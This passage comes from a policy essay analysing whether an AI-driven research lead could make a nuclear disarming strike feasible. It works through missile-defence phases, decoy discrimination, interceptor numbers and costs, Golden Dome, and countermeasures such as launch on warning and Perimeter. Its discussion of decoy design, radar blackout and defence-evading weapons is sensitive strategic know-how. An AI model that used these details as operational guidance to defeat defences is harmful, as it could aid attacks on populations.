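A first strike would probably miss some weapons, and the attacker would then have to rely on missile defence. Pimpale thinks missile defence largely determines whether a disarming strike is feasible, because a good one makes up for failures everywhere else. No country has a good enough defence today. To build one, a state with a research lead would have to find a way to tell warheads from decoys and make interceptors cheap enough to buy by the thousand.

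### Why a weakened retaliation is easier to stop

An interceptor is a rocket carrying a *kill vehicle*, a small craft that steers into the path of a missile or warhead and destroys it by colliding with it. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 interceptors, each with a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target. If Russia fired all 1,796 of its deployed warheads, about 1,300 would get through. If a first strike had left Russia with 90 warheads, the attacker could fire 11 interceptors at each. It would have a 96 per cent chance of stopping them all, provided each shot's chance of hitting was independent of the others and Russia used no decoys.

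Each surviving missile would also be easier to intercept. Crews who have lost contact with their commanders cannot easily time their missiles to arrive together and overwhelm the defence. The strike may also have destroyed the weapons the victim would have used against the attacker's satellites and radars. Because the attacker chooses when to strike, it can have its ships in position, and it can treat any missile the victim launches as hostile without checking.

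Pimpale therefore thinks that a state with a large lead in AI could stop a few dozen surviving missiles, but probably not an intact arsenal. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, notes that planned American interceptors would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike.

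A missed submarine would still be a hard case, because it can fire all its missiles from one place within minutes.

### Boost, midcourse and re-entry

A defence can try to stop a long-range missile in three phases of its flight. The times below are the American Physical Society's for a missile flying from North Korea to the United States.

| Phase | Time available | What helps the defence | Main obstacle |
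|---|---|---|---|
| Boost, while the engines burn | 3–5 minutes | The exhaust is bright, and the warheads are still on the missile | Interceptors must already be close |
| Midcourse, coasting through space | 20–30 minutes | There is time for several shots, and one base can protect a large area | Light decoys look like warheads |
| Re-entry into the atmosphere | Less than a minute | Air slows light decoys more than warheads | Each battery protects only a small area |

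To hit a missile during boost, an interceptor based on land, at sea or in the air usually has to start within about 500 kilometres of the collision point. It must fly at 5 kilometres a second or more and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. Many Russian and Chinese missiles are too far inland for that, so hitting them would require interceptors in orbit. A ship could get close enough to intercept a submarine's missiles, but only if the attacker knew where the submarine was, and then the attacker could sink the submarine instead.

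Even an interceptor that arrives in time has to find the missile's dim body beside its bright exhaust while the missile accelerates. The missile can manoeuvre, or release its warhead before the last stage finishes burning. A hit may stop the missile without destroying the warhead, which could then fall short and explode in another country.

The atmosphere separates light decoys from warheads during re-entry, but only in about the last ten seconds before the warhead explodes. The American Sprint missile, built to intercept warheads in those seconds and briefly deployed in the 1970s, accelerated at about 100 times the force of gravity and reached ten times the speed of sound in under five seconds. Its range was so short that a large city might have needed several batteries.

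Local defences also let the victim choose where to concentrate its surviving warheads. An attacker that puts 40 interceptors around each of 50 cities needs 2,000 in total, but a surviving submarine that fires all its warheads at one city faces only 40. It could also target a city with no defences.

### Decoys in space

Midcourse offers the most time, so American homeland defences have concentrated on it. But space has no air to slow light objects, so a balloon and a warhead released at the same speed follow the same path. A missile can release many aluminium-coated plastic balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors. It can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty ones alongside it, or give every object a different shape and temperature so that none matches what the defence expects.

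The defence has little time to examine the objects up close. The kill vehicle's own sensors detect them about a minute before impact, as points of light, and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds. Before that minute, the defence depends on distant radars and satellites.

Better algorithms could help with some of this without any data on the enemy's decoys. They could track hundreds of objects at once, pick out spent rocket stages and other debris, and combine radar and infrared measurements, though current American kill vehicles have little ability to receive such data after they separate from their rockets. Algorithms could also use physical clues that apply to any decoy. A thin balloon warms in sunlight and cools in shadow faster than a solid warhead, and how an object spins depends on how its mass is distributed.

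An opponent who knows about these clues can hide them, for example by putting a small heater in each balloon. If ten balloons then produce the same sensor readings and one holds a warhead, no algorithm can have better than a one in ten chance of picking the right one. The defence has to shoot at all ten or find another way to measure them.

Training software on the wrong decoys could be worse than not training it at all, because it would produce false confidence. In American tests that included decoys, engineers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. Emulated engineers could invent thousands of more realistic decoys and practise against them, which would make surprises rarer. But the victim needs only one design that they did not think of. If it wants to hide a warhead inside a balloon, it can also test the balloon indoors,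 where the attacker may never see it.

A more promising approach is to push the objects and see how they move. A laser pulse can do this by vaporising a little of an object's surface. The same push changes the speed of a 1-kilogram decoy balloon 300 times as much as that of a 300-kilogram warhead. The method works on decoys the attacker has never seen, and the victim could defeat it only by making decoys heavier, which would leave less room for warheads.

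Pimpale considers solid-state lasers, which run on electricity, the best candidates for this. Lockheed Martin built one in 2023 with a continuous output of 300 kilowatts. But nobody has shown that such a laser can sort real warheads from decoys at the necessary range. In its 2022 budget request, the Pentagon dropped funding for a less ambitious plan to track and identify objects in space with lasers mounted on drones.

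The victim could also blind the defence's radars by exploding a warhead in space. According to the American Physical Society, a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of electrically charged gas more than 400 kilometres across, and the main American tracking radars could not follow targets through it. The signal loss falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so it is only a hundredth as large at ten times the frequency. High-frequency radars might still track objects for part of their flight, but would have more trouble identifying them. Even a badly damaged force could attempt such an explosion, since it takes only one warhead and little coordination.

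### What today's interceptors could stop

The United States' Ground-based Midcourse Defense system has 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles in space, 40 in Alaska and four in California. They hit the target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, or 55 per cent. At that rate, four interceptors fired at one warhead have about a 96 per cent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴), if their failures are independent. With four assigned to each warhead, the 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads and would have a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all.

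Twenty tests are too few to measure the hit rate precisely. Eleven hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent, which puts the chance of stopping a warhead with four interceptors between 78 and 99.7 per cent. The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and planners timed every successful test so that the sun would light up the target.

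If the first strike missed one submarine with 40 warheads, the best use of the 44 interceptors would be to fire one at each warhead and a second at four of them. About 17 warheads would still get through.

The defence could save interceptors by firing one, checking the result, and firing again only after a miss. With a limit of four shots, it would use 1.7 interceptors per warhead on average, so 44 would cover about 25 warheads instead of the 11 it could cover by firing four at each. The United States has never tested its system this way, and it has no reliable way to confirm that an interceptor has destroyed a warhead.

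For a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 40 warheads at the present hit rate, the attacker would need nine interceptors for each. The total then depends on how many decoys it has to shoot at:

| Convincing decoys per warhead | Interceptors needed | Cost at $70 million each | Cost at $3 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | $25 billion | $1 billion |
| 9 | 3,600 | $252 billion | $11 billion |
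| 99 | 36,000 | $2.5 trillion | $108 billion |

An existing interceptor costs about $70 million. Pimpale expects AI to cut that to about $3 million by automating most of the design work, and cites the small-rocket company Rocket Lab, which spent $5.7 million per launch in 2024. But ten times as many convincing decoys would cancel a tenfold fall in price.

Pimpale also proposes putting dozens of small kill vehicles on each rocket, and thinks it highly likely that they could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. If each kill vehicle had a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, stopping all 320 warheads with 95 per cent confidence would take 11 per warhead, or 3,520 in total. Only 176 rockets would be needed if each carried 20. The number is modest because the calculation leaves out decoys and faults that could make many kill vehicles fail together, and cheaper rockets would not make either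 problem less important.

Interceptors are getting more expensive under the current programme. The Pentagon has estimated that 31 Next Generation Interceptors, ten of them for testing, will cost $18 billion, or more than half a billion dollars each. Each will carry several kill vehicles, and the first should enter service around 2028. A full test of the present system costs $200 million to $300 million, and cheaper engineers, emulated or not, would reduce only part of that.

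Defences have done better in war, against easier targets. When Iran attacked Israel in April 2024, about 60 ballistic missiles flew far enough to threaten their targets, and the defenders appear to have intercepted 60 to 80 per cent of them. Iran had given advance warning, and the missiles travelled at less than half the speed of an intercontinental warhead. They carried conventional explosives, so the ten or so that hit did little damage. For these reasons, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* rejects Israel's experience as evidence that the United States could stop a nuclear attack.

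### Why orbiting interceptors come in thousands

Interceptors in orbit can reach missiles launched from anywhere during boost, before they release their warheads and decoys. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most of the interceptors are too far from a given launch site to reach a missile in time.

The American Physical Society worked out how many space-based interceptors would be needed against two North Korean missiles launched from a single area. The Hwasong-15 burns liquid fuel for up to 289 seconds. An interceptor that leaves its satellite 65 seconds after launch can hit it up to about 1,000 kilometres away. A circle of that radius covers 0.6 per cent of the Earth's surface, so it takes hundreds of interceptors to keep one always in range. The solid-fuel Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170 seconds. Interceptors have roughly half as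 long to reach it, so each covers about a quarter of the area and the defence needs about four times as many.

| Missiles launched together | No time to decide | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 | 400 | 500 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

These figures are minimums because they assume that every interceptor works, that the missiles use no countermeasures, and that the defence leaves out Alaska and the northern cities of the mainland. The orbits reach only 45 degrees of latitude, so covering Russia's northern submarines would take more interceptors.

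The number of interceptors needed grows in proportion to the number of missiles, because each interceptor can be used only once. However, new interceptors move into range over about 200 seconds, so the defence can treat missiles launched further apart than that as separate attacks. Pimpale puts a submarine's firing rate at about one missile a minute, so it could launch no more than four in any 200 seconds. If its missiles burned as fast as the Hwasong-18, stopping four at a time would take 6,400 interceptors, assuming the defence spent no time deciding whether to fire.

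An attacker could accept that column of the table during a first strike, since it would not need to determine whether a launch was hostile. It could also time the strike so that extra interceptors were overhead while the victim was deciding whether to launch on warning. That advantage would last only a few minutes, and a submarine could wait for days before launching.

A network of orbiting interceptors described as defensive could also help a first strike by delaying the victim's decision to fire. The interceptors are fast and manoeuvrable enough to hit satellites, possibly even those in high orbits that the victim relies on for early warning.

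### Golden Dome

The United States is trying to build such a network. In January 2025, President Trump ordered a defence against all kinds of missile attack, including from Russia and China, in a programme later named Golden Dome. Its most disputed part is a fleet of orbiting interceptors. No such fleet exists yet (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*).

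The official plan is now narrower than the order. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in a September speech General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave priority to stopping attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on national leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, will connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, will add new technologies such as lasers.

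Twelve companies are competing to build the space interceptors. They passed ground tests in the summer of 2026, and flight tests will begin in 2027. Each team that completes the next round will receive $126 million, and the Space Force expects to pay a total of $3.2 billion in prizes before deciding whether to buy a full fleet.

Estimates of the cost differ widely. Trump first gave a figure of $175 billion, and in March 2026 Guetlein put it at $185 billion over ten years. In May the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system broadly matching the order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* describes that system as having four layers of interceptors, including 7,800 interceptors in orbit and 60 long-range interceptors at each of three ground bases. The orbiting layer accounts for about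 70 per cent of the cost of buying the system but could deal with only ten intercontinental missiles at once.

The two estimates describe different systems. PBS News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes CBO as calling its design "one illustrative approach", and the Pentagon had refused to brief CBO's analysts on the real plan. Guetlein says outside estimates misunderstand the design. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that CBO had to assume the number and type of orbiting interceptors. But if Golden Dome costs far less because it is designed to stop a much smaller attack, it is not a cheaper shield against Russia or China.

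Money is also becoming harder to get. In 2025, Congress provided $24 billion for missile defence through a special budget bill, including $5.6 billion for space interceptors. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reported in November 2026 that a Republican-led Senate committee had cut the administration's next request and warned that relying on such bills threatened the programme. The programme's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said work was continuing with money already committed (*CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, DefenseScoop, 2026). A former Pentagon official doubted that the programme would survive a change of president (*Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, Waterman, 2026).

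### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale proposes a fleet more than ten times the size of CBO's for about a sixtieth of the total price of CBO's system. Launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost $10 billion if reusable rockets cut the price of reaching orbit to $100 a kilogram. Building them would cost another $10 billion if AI and mass production cut the price of each to $100,000. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), a shorter article, describes a fleet of only tens of thousands.

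The larger number is reasonable for stopping the missiles from one missed submarine. Suppose the submarine has 16 fast-burning missiles and fires one a minute, and each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping all 16, the attacker would need to fire eight interceptors at each missile. By the American Physical Society's figures, this would require about 51,000 interceptors in total, or about 205,000 if the submarine could fire all 16 missiles within 200 seconds.

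Pimpale's price is much harder to accept, as a comparison with other estimates shows:

| Basis for the price | Each interceptor in orbit | 100,000 of them |
|---|---|---|
| American Physical Society, using 2012 cost estimates | $18–33 million | $1.8–3.3 trillion |
| CBO, if the fleet is replaced every five years | about $23 million | $2.3 trillion |
| SpaceX's Starlink satellites, by weight | about $1.8 million | $180 billion |
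| Pimpale | $200,000 | $20 billion |

Starlink, SpaceX's network of communication satellites, is the most useful comparison because SpaceX built the satellites in large numbers and tried to keep costs low. At the same price per tonne, 100,000 interceptors would be expensive but affordable for a country that spends over $800 billion a year on defence. But an interceptor is harder to build than a communication satellite because it has to hit an accelerating missile. Pimpale notes in the shorter article that a star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 today, the entire budget for building one interceptor.

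Interceptors in orbit would also need replacing, because drag from the thin upper atmosphere could bring them down within about five years. Keeping 100,000 in orbit would then require launching about 20,000 a year.

The American Physical Society study, co-chaired by Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, explains why the side launching missiles has usually had the advantage. That side chooses when and where to launch, and it can fire several missiles at once, use cheap decoys, or attack the few large radars that the defence depends on. One more missile costs it about $20 million, and the study estimates that stopping that missile from orbit would cost the defence roughly 1,000 times as much.

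Pimpale replies that AI could reverse this *cost-exchange ratio*, the amount one side must spend to cancel each unit of spending by the other. But Pimpale's own prices would not reverse it for orbiting interceptors. Each fast-burning missile added to a salvo requires another 1,600 interceptors. At $200,000 each, they would cost $320 million, still 16 times the cost of the missile.

A first strike improves the ratio much more. If it destroys 95 per cent of the victim's missiles on the ground, the victim has to buy 20 missiles, for $400 million, to have one more to fire. The attacker would then spend slightly less on interceptors than the victim spent on missiles, but it would also need warheads to destroy the other 19. At best the two sides would spend about the same, and only if Pimpale's very low prices are right.

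Grego's evidence is also limited, because the study looks 15 years ahead and does not consider a sudden acceleration of research. Its objections about cost would weaken if a research lead made manufacturing much cheaper, but balloons would still hide warheads just as well. Boost-phase interceptors avoid that problem, which is why Pimpale's plan depends so heavily on them.

### Weapons that avoid missile defence

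A victim that expects its missiles to fail can deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia has announced several, partly in response to American missile defences. The best known is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo about 24 metres long that is meant to explode off an enemy's coast. It travels underwater, so interceptors in space or on land cannot hit it.

Pimpale does not regard Poseidon as a major threat. Outsiders have verified little of what Russia says about it, it can reach only coastal targets, and a first strike might destroy the submarines that carry it. Russia claims a speed of up to 100 knots. At that speed, Poseidon would need about 38 hours to travel 7,000 kilometres, and sonar near the coast could probably detect it approaching.

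This may be too confident. A torpedo slower than Poseidon could hit it only from ahead, so the defender would need weapons along every stretch of coast it wanted to protect. Russia might also station Poseidons on the seabed, where they would make no noise until they started their engines, so an attacker that could find submarines by the noise of their machinery might not find them.

Other weapons avoid only part of a defence:

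| Weapon | What it avoids | What could still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic glide vehicle | Interceptors that work only in space | Orbiting interceptors during boost, or local defences |
| Cruise missile | All defences against ballistic missiles | Fighters and air defences, if they detect it |
| Weapon that enters orbit before descending | Radars that face the usual direction of attack | Orbiting interceptors during boost |
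| Short-range missile fired from a ship near the coast | Defences designed for long-range missiles | Local defences, or finding the ship first |

Glide vehicles are heavy, so fewer fit on each missile. Russia's Sarmat can carry three of them or 16 ordinary warheads, and Pimpale guesses that a submarine would carry three to five. Russia is also developing Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Its range is in theory unlimited, so it could take a roundabout route and approach from a direction with few radars.

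An attacker would need a separate defence against each of these, as well as some protection against the smuggled bombs that Boyd describes. It might build them all if research and manufacturing became cheap enough, but most would be local, so it would have to repeat them around every city.

As a last resort, the victim could threaten to explode bombs designed to produce as much fallout as possible on its own territory. The wind would carry some of the fallout to the attacker, and interceptors could not stop it. Pimpale thinks this threat might deter even a far more advanced state, but most of the fallout would land near the explosion, and the victim's own people would suffer first.

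## Whether the attacker can build faster than the victim can adapt

A research lead first produces designs, software and analysis. The attacker would still have to use these to build satellites, interceptors and undersea sensors, and a rival that noticed could spend the same years protecting its own forces. The outcome depends on how much of the attacker's programme can be sped up by emulations, and on how much the rival can do without emulations of its own.

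### What faster thinking can shorten

Emulations would help much more with some parts of a weapons programme than with others.

| Part | What emulations could do quickly | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | Design, analysis, software and paperwork | Very little |
| Experiment | Plan tests, interpret results, replace some tests with simulation | Test flights and trials at sea |
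| Production | Design factories and trace faults | Building the factories and making the parts |
| Deployment | Plan orbits, routes and training | Launching satellites, laying sensors, training crews |
| Intelligence on the target | Search existing recordings and photographs | Waiting for the rival's forces to patrol, exercise and move |

Intelligence gathering can be slow because its pace depends on the rival's actions. British submarine patrols now last 150 to 200 days, so an attacker that wanted to observe five in a row would need at least two years, however quickly it analyzed the data.

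If the stages follow one another, the length of the programme is:

*total time = thinking time ÷ speedup + physical time*

Suppose a programme needs four years of thinking and six years of physical work, or ten years in total. A tenfold speedup in thinking cuts the total to 6.4 years, and a hundredfold speedup cuts it to just over six. Faster thinking alone can't bring the total below six years, and the first tenfold speedup provides nine tenths of the possible saving.

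Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies it to chip design. If writing a design takes a fifth of the total time and AI does it 20 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.235 times faster. Even if the writing were instant, the whole job would go only 1.25 times faster.

The stages of real programmes overlap, so engineers may start building before they finish designing. This shortens the total time, but faster thinking cannot shorten the longest series of physical steps that must be done in order.

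The most expensive American weapons programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026). Part of that time is spent finishing research, which emulations could speed up. Between 2018 and 2025, 40 programmes entered a faster route meant to take five years, and 18 of them started with immature technologies.

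Caution and bureaucracy take up another part of the time, and a determined government can cut both without any emulations. The United States started its Polaris missile programme in 1956 and had the first Polaris submarine on patrol in 1960. The 12-year average is therefore a poor guide to how fast either side could move if it thought its survival depended on speed.

### Whether the physical work can shrink

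Research can also shorten the six years of physical work in the example. Emulated engineers could simulate a weapon thousands of times before anyone built one, choose designs that are easy to manufacture, and prepare several versions to test in parallel.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) estimates that AI could speed up thinking tasks about 100 times and physical experiments about 25 times. Applied to the whole example, those speedups would cut ten years to less than four months.

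Biomedical experiments are easier to speed up, though, because robots can run many small ones side by side, whereas a missile test or a submarine hunt is large, expensive and hard to repeat. If only two of the six years of physical work were laboratory work that could go 25 times faster, the programme would still take a little over four years. Simulation also leaves out whatever the engineers do not know about the ocean or the rival's decoys.

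Automated factories could make a bigger difference. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up robotics enough to automate the production of computer chips. If robots could also build more factories, output would grow exponentially. A plant that made 1,000 interceptors in its first year and doubled its output every year would pass a total of 100,000 in its seventh year. If its output doubled every six months instead, the plant would pass that total in its fifth year.

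Nobody has built factories that multiply like this, and experts disagree about how soon anyone could. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI is likely to bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". It also cites sceptics who reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before anyone can use them.

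### Pimpale's argument about cost

Pimpale makes the most detailed case that a research lead would let the attacker build faster than the victim can adapt. In Pimpale's scenario, set in the mid-2030s, AI agents do most design and programming, while people run the experiments and deal with suppliers. Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike.

The argument starts from the claim that known technologies could already find, destroy or intercept most nuclear weapons, but cost too much to deploy in the necessary numbers. AI would make them affordable by doing the intellectual work that accounts for much of the price of aerospace products. The country leading in AI could then build radar satellites, undersea drones and interceptors at the same time. Its rival, without comparable AI, would pay as much as before for every new missile or decoy.

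In this way AI would reverse the cost-exchange ratio. Pimpale estimates that the leader could carry out a disarming strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The leader might never need to strike, because a rival that knew it could not retaliate might give in.

As evidence, Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of spending | Share of the total | What it pays for |
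|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers, plus test hardware and propellant |
| Sales and administration | 21–22% | Finance, contracts, legal work and compliance |
| Making and launching products | 31–51% | Technicians, production engineers, materials and components |

Components could get cheaper too. The physical parts of a star tracker that sells for over $100,000 may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the rest goes toward research and testing costs, which the maker has to recover from few sales. Military products cost still more because they need extra paperwork and engineers with security clearances. Pimpale points out that a government would have to clear an AI only once and could then copy it.

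Emulations could do the same office work, and a government could give one trusted engineer a security clearance and make thousands of copies. They would save money only if running one cost less than paying a human engineer. If each needed a room full of costly computers, emulations could make the programme faster but more expensive.

### What the company accounts can support

Even if AI did all the research, sales and administration for free, the two companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their costs. That would be a two- or threefold reduction, whereas Pimpale expects costs to fall about tenfold. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching the products would also have to fall by about two thirds at one company and four fifths at the other.

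Cheaper components would provide some of this. If components make up half of the 51 per cent, and suppliers cut their prices in the same proportion as the rocket company, the remaining cost would be about 39 per cent of the original.

Mass production also weakens the argument. If a new interceptor costs $10 billion to develop, development adds $100 million to the price of each one in a fleet of 100, but only $100,000 in a fleet of 100,000. Free research would save the most per interceptor in small fleets, but the attacker needs large ones. Any country that orders star trackers by the thousand can expect them to get much cheaper, whether or not it has AI.

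Pimpale also cites a 2021 article by the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues, which placed aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, about level with real estate. Exposure measures how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how far prices would fall.

The estimate of two to five years also partly conflicts with Pimpale's estimate of three to five years to build the missile defences, on which the plan depends. Two years would be enough only if the leader had started on the defences before it gained its lead, perhaps through a programme such as Golden Dome. Launching 100,000 one-tonne interceptors on rockets that each carried 100 tonnes would take 1,000 flights, or nearly one a day for three years.

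Pimpale accepts that production could be the main limit, because much of the knowledge needed to run a factory is tacit, held by workers but never written down. An emulated production engineer would keep that knowledge, but a new product would create new problems that somebody would have to solve on a real production line.

### If the rival's costs fall too

The assumption that the rival's costs stay the same is even harder to justify. Pimpale illustrates how interceptors could become cheaper than missiles with an example in which a missile's price stays at $1 million while an interceptor's falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. If AI also made the rival's missile ten times cheaper, the two weapons would cost the same.

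Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. If the attacker's programme took four years and the rival stayed seven months behind, the rival would match the AI the attacker started with for more than three of those years. The attacker would need a lead of several years, or one that grew quickly. Pimpale expects leads to grow once AI does much of the work of improving AI and governments stop researchers from carrying secrets between companies. Russia would be more exposed than China because it has no comparable AI industry, although Pimpale expects Russia to use freely available models several years behind the best.

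A rival could also catch up by theft. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Emulations might be harder to steal than other AI because they could be much larger. A human brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses, so an emulation that stored just ten bytes for each would fill a petabyte. Copying that much data over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine days, compared with about an hour for an AI model of a few terabytes. However, a spy who could carry the data out on hard drives would not need to send it over a network.

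### What a threatened state can do

The rival does not have to match the attacker's technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that many ways of protecting nuclear forces are "pretty low-tech". Goldstein and Salib (2025) write in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves rely on technology from the 1940s and 1950s and are not connected to networks that an enemy could hack.

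The following table gives the main responses that protect a whole nuclear force. The lead times are rough estimates.

| Response | Lead time | Advanced research needed | Effect on the risk of accidental war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alert levels and disperse forces | Hours to days | None | Raises it |
| Adopt launch on warning | Days with existing sensors, years without | None beyond the sensors | Raises it a great deal |
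| Delegate launch authority | Days to months | None | Raises it |
| Give submarine captains sealed orders | Days | None | Raises it slightly |
| Load stored warheads onto missiles | Weeks to more than a year | None | Little direct effect |
| Build more launchers of existing types | 2–5 years | None | Little direct effect |
| Build new missile submarines | About a decade | Some | Little direct effect |
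| Build an automatic retaliation system | A few years | None for a simple one | Raises it, most of all without human control |
| Hide weapons outside the regular forces | Months | None | Raises the risk of theft or unauthorised use |
| Threaten indiscriminate destruction | Months | Little | Makes any mistake far worse |

The victim's fastest responses can undo years of the attacker's preparation. If China sent its 132 mobile launchers out of their garrisons, the attacker would need more than a thousand warheads to target them instead of a few dozen. But a country cannot keep everything dispersed forever, because crews tire and vehicles wear out. Winter-Levy also warned that launchers driven faster to avoid attack would have more accidents.

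A country can begin moving to launch on warning by changing its orders. A Clinton administration official said in 1997 that American policy was to wait for confirmed nuclear explosions before retaliating, but the government has always kept the option of firing sooner. The Soviet Union generally planned to absorb an attack first. In 2024, Putin announced a policy that allows Russia to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that a massive air and space attack has crossed its border.

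Past false alarms show how dangerous such policies could be. Pimpale describes a night in 1980 when Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard that hundreds of missiles were on their way. About a minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned that the warning was a mistake. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a missile launch.

Building more weapons is safer but slower. China's arsenal grew from just over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, or nearly 80 a year, according to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale. Russia and the United States could expand faster at first by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles. Russia has about 2,600 in storage and the United States about 1,900. This would make each surviving missile more destructive, but it would not add to the targets an attacker has to hit.

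If the victim builds more launchers, the attacker has more targets to hit. In Lieber and Press's 2006 model, as Pimpale summarises it, an attack on Russia needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target. At that rate, the 1,770 warheads the United States now deploys would cover about 490 targets. Greater accuracy has since reduced the number of warheads needed per silo, but the victim could also leave some new silos empty and make the attacker hit them all.

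Submarines are the slowest nuclear launchers to replace. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031, and plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that this pace may be too slow if AI greatly accelerates science. A country could respond sooner by changing where its existing submarines patrol or by adding other kinds of launchers.

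Pimpale agrees that building more weapons would work in the short term but expects it to fail later, because the leader could counter each addition more cheaply and improve its systems faster. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome some countermeasures.

Who is right depends largely on whether the attacker can counter the rival's defences with new software or needs new hardware. If the rival introduces a new decoy after six months of work, emulations might write software to recognise it within days. If recognising it requires a new sensor in orbit that takes two years to build and launch, the rival can introduce three more decoys before the first one stops working. Faster research helps the attacker much more in the first case than in the second.

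### Automatic retaliation and delegated authority

An attacker may try to kill the leaders who can order retaliation, or cut them off from their forces. The victim can prepare by arranging for someone else to give the order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

The best-known automatic retaliation system is the Soviet Union's Perimeter, also called Dead Hand. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, earth tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

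Accounts differ on whether Perimeter left the final decision to a person. Ford, a former US arms control official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (2026) that the designers apparently meant it to launch the remaining arsenal by itself, and believes Russia still has it in service. Pimpale's account includes the officer in the bunker. It cites the retired Soviet general Danilevich, who said that planners briefly considered a fully automatic system but thought the risk of accidental war too great. Danilevich's testimony makes the version with the officer more likely.

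Each British missile submarine carries a *letter of last resort* from the prime minister. If the captain concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he or she opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. An attacker cannot hack a paper letter in a safe, but a captain who had lost contact for some other reason could misjudge what had happened at home.

None of these arrangements protects the weapons themselves. Suppose an attack leaves 12 missiles and has an even chance of stopping the launch order for all of them. The victim would fire six on average. A perfect automatic system would raise that to 12, but it would have nothing to launch if the attack had destroyed every missile. Automatic retaliation therefore helps most against an attacker that depends on disrupting command networks.

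The attacker might also try to deceive the system. Rendall and colleagues warn that enemies can manipulate advanced AI, and think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state would be safer with simple sensors and a human officer than with complicated software that its rival understood better. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

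Even a small annual chance of error adds up over time. If an automatic system had a 1 per cent chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance of a mistaken launch within 20 years would be about 18 per cent. Cutting the annual chance to 0.1 per cent would reduce the 20-year chance to about 2 per cent. A government could reduce the danger further by switching the system on only in a crisis, but the system would then offer no protection against a surprise attack in peacetime.

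A system can deter only if the rival knows about it and believes it will work. Schwartz and Horowitz tested how people respond to automated threats in experiments with British members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia threatened nuclear use if NATO took certain steps to help Estonia. All three experiments gave some evidence that automating the threat made it more credible or effective, but the results were inconsistent. Members of the public thought automation made accidental use more likely, while the politicians did not.

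The experiments were about an invader's threats, which are harder to believe than a threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Automation may add less credibility to ordinary deterrence because the threat to retaliate is already fairly believable.

### Hidden stockpiles and fallout

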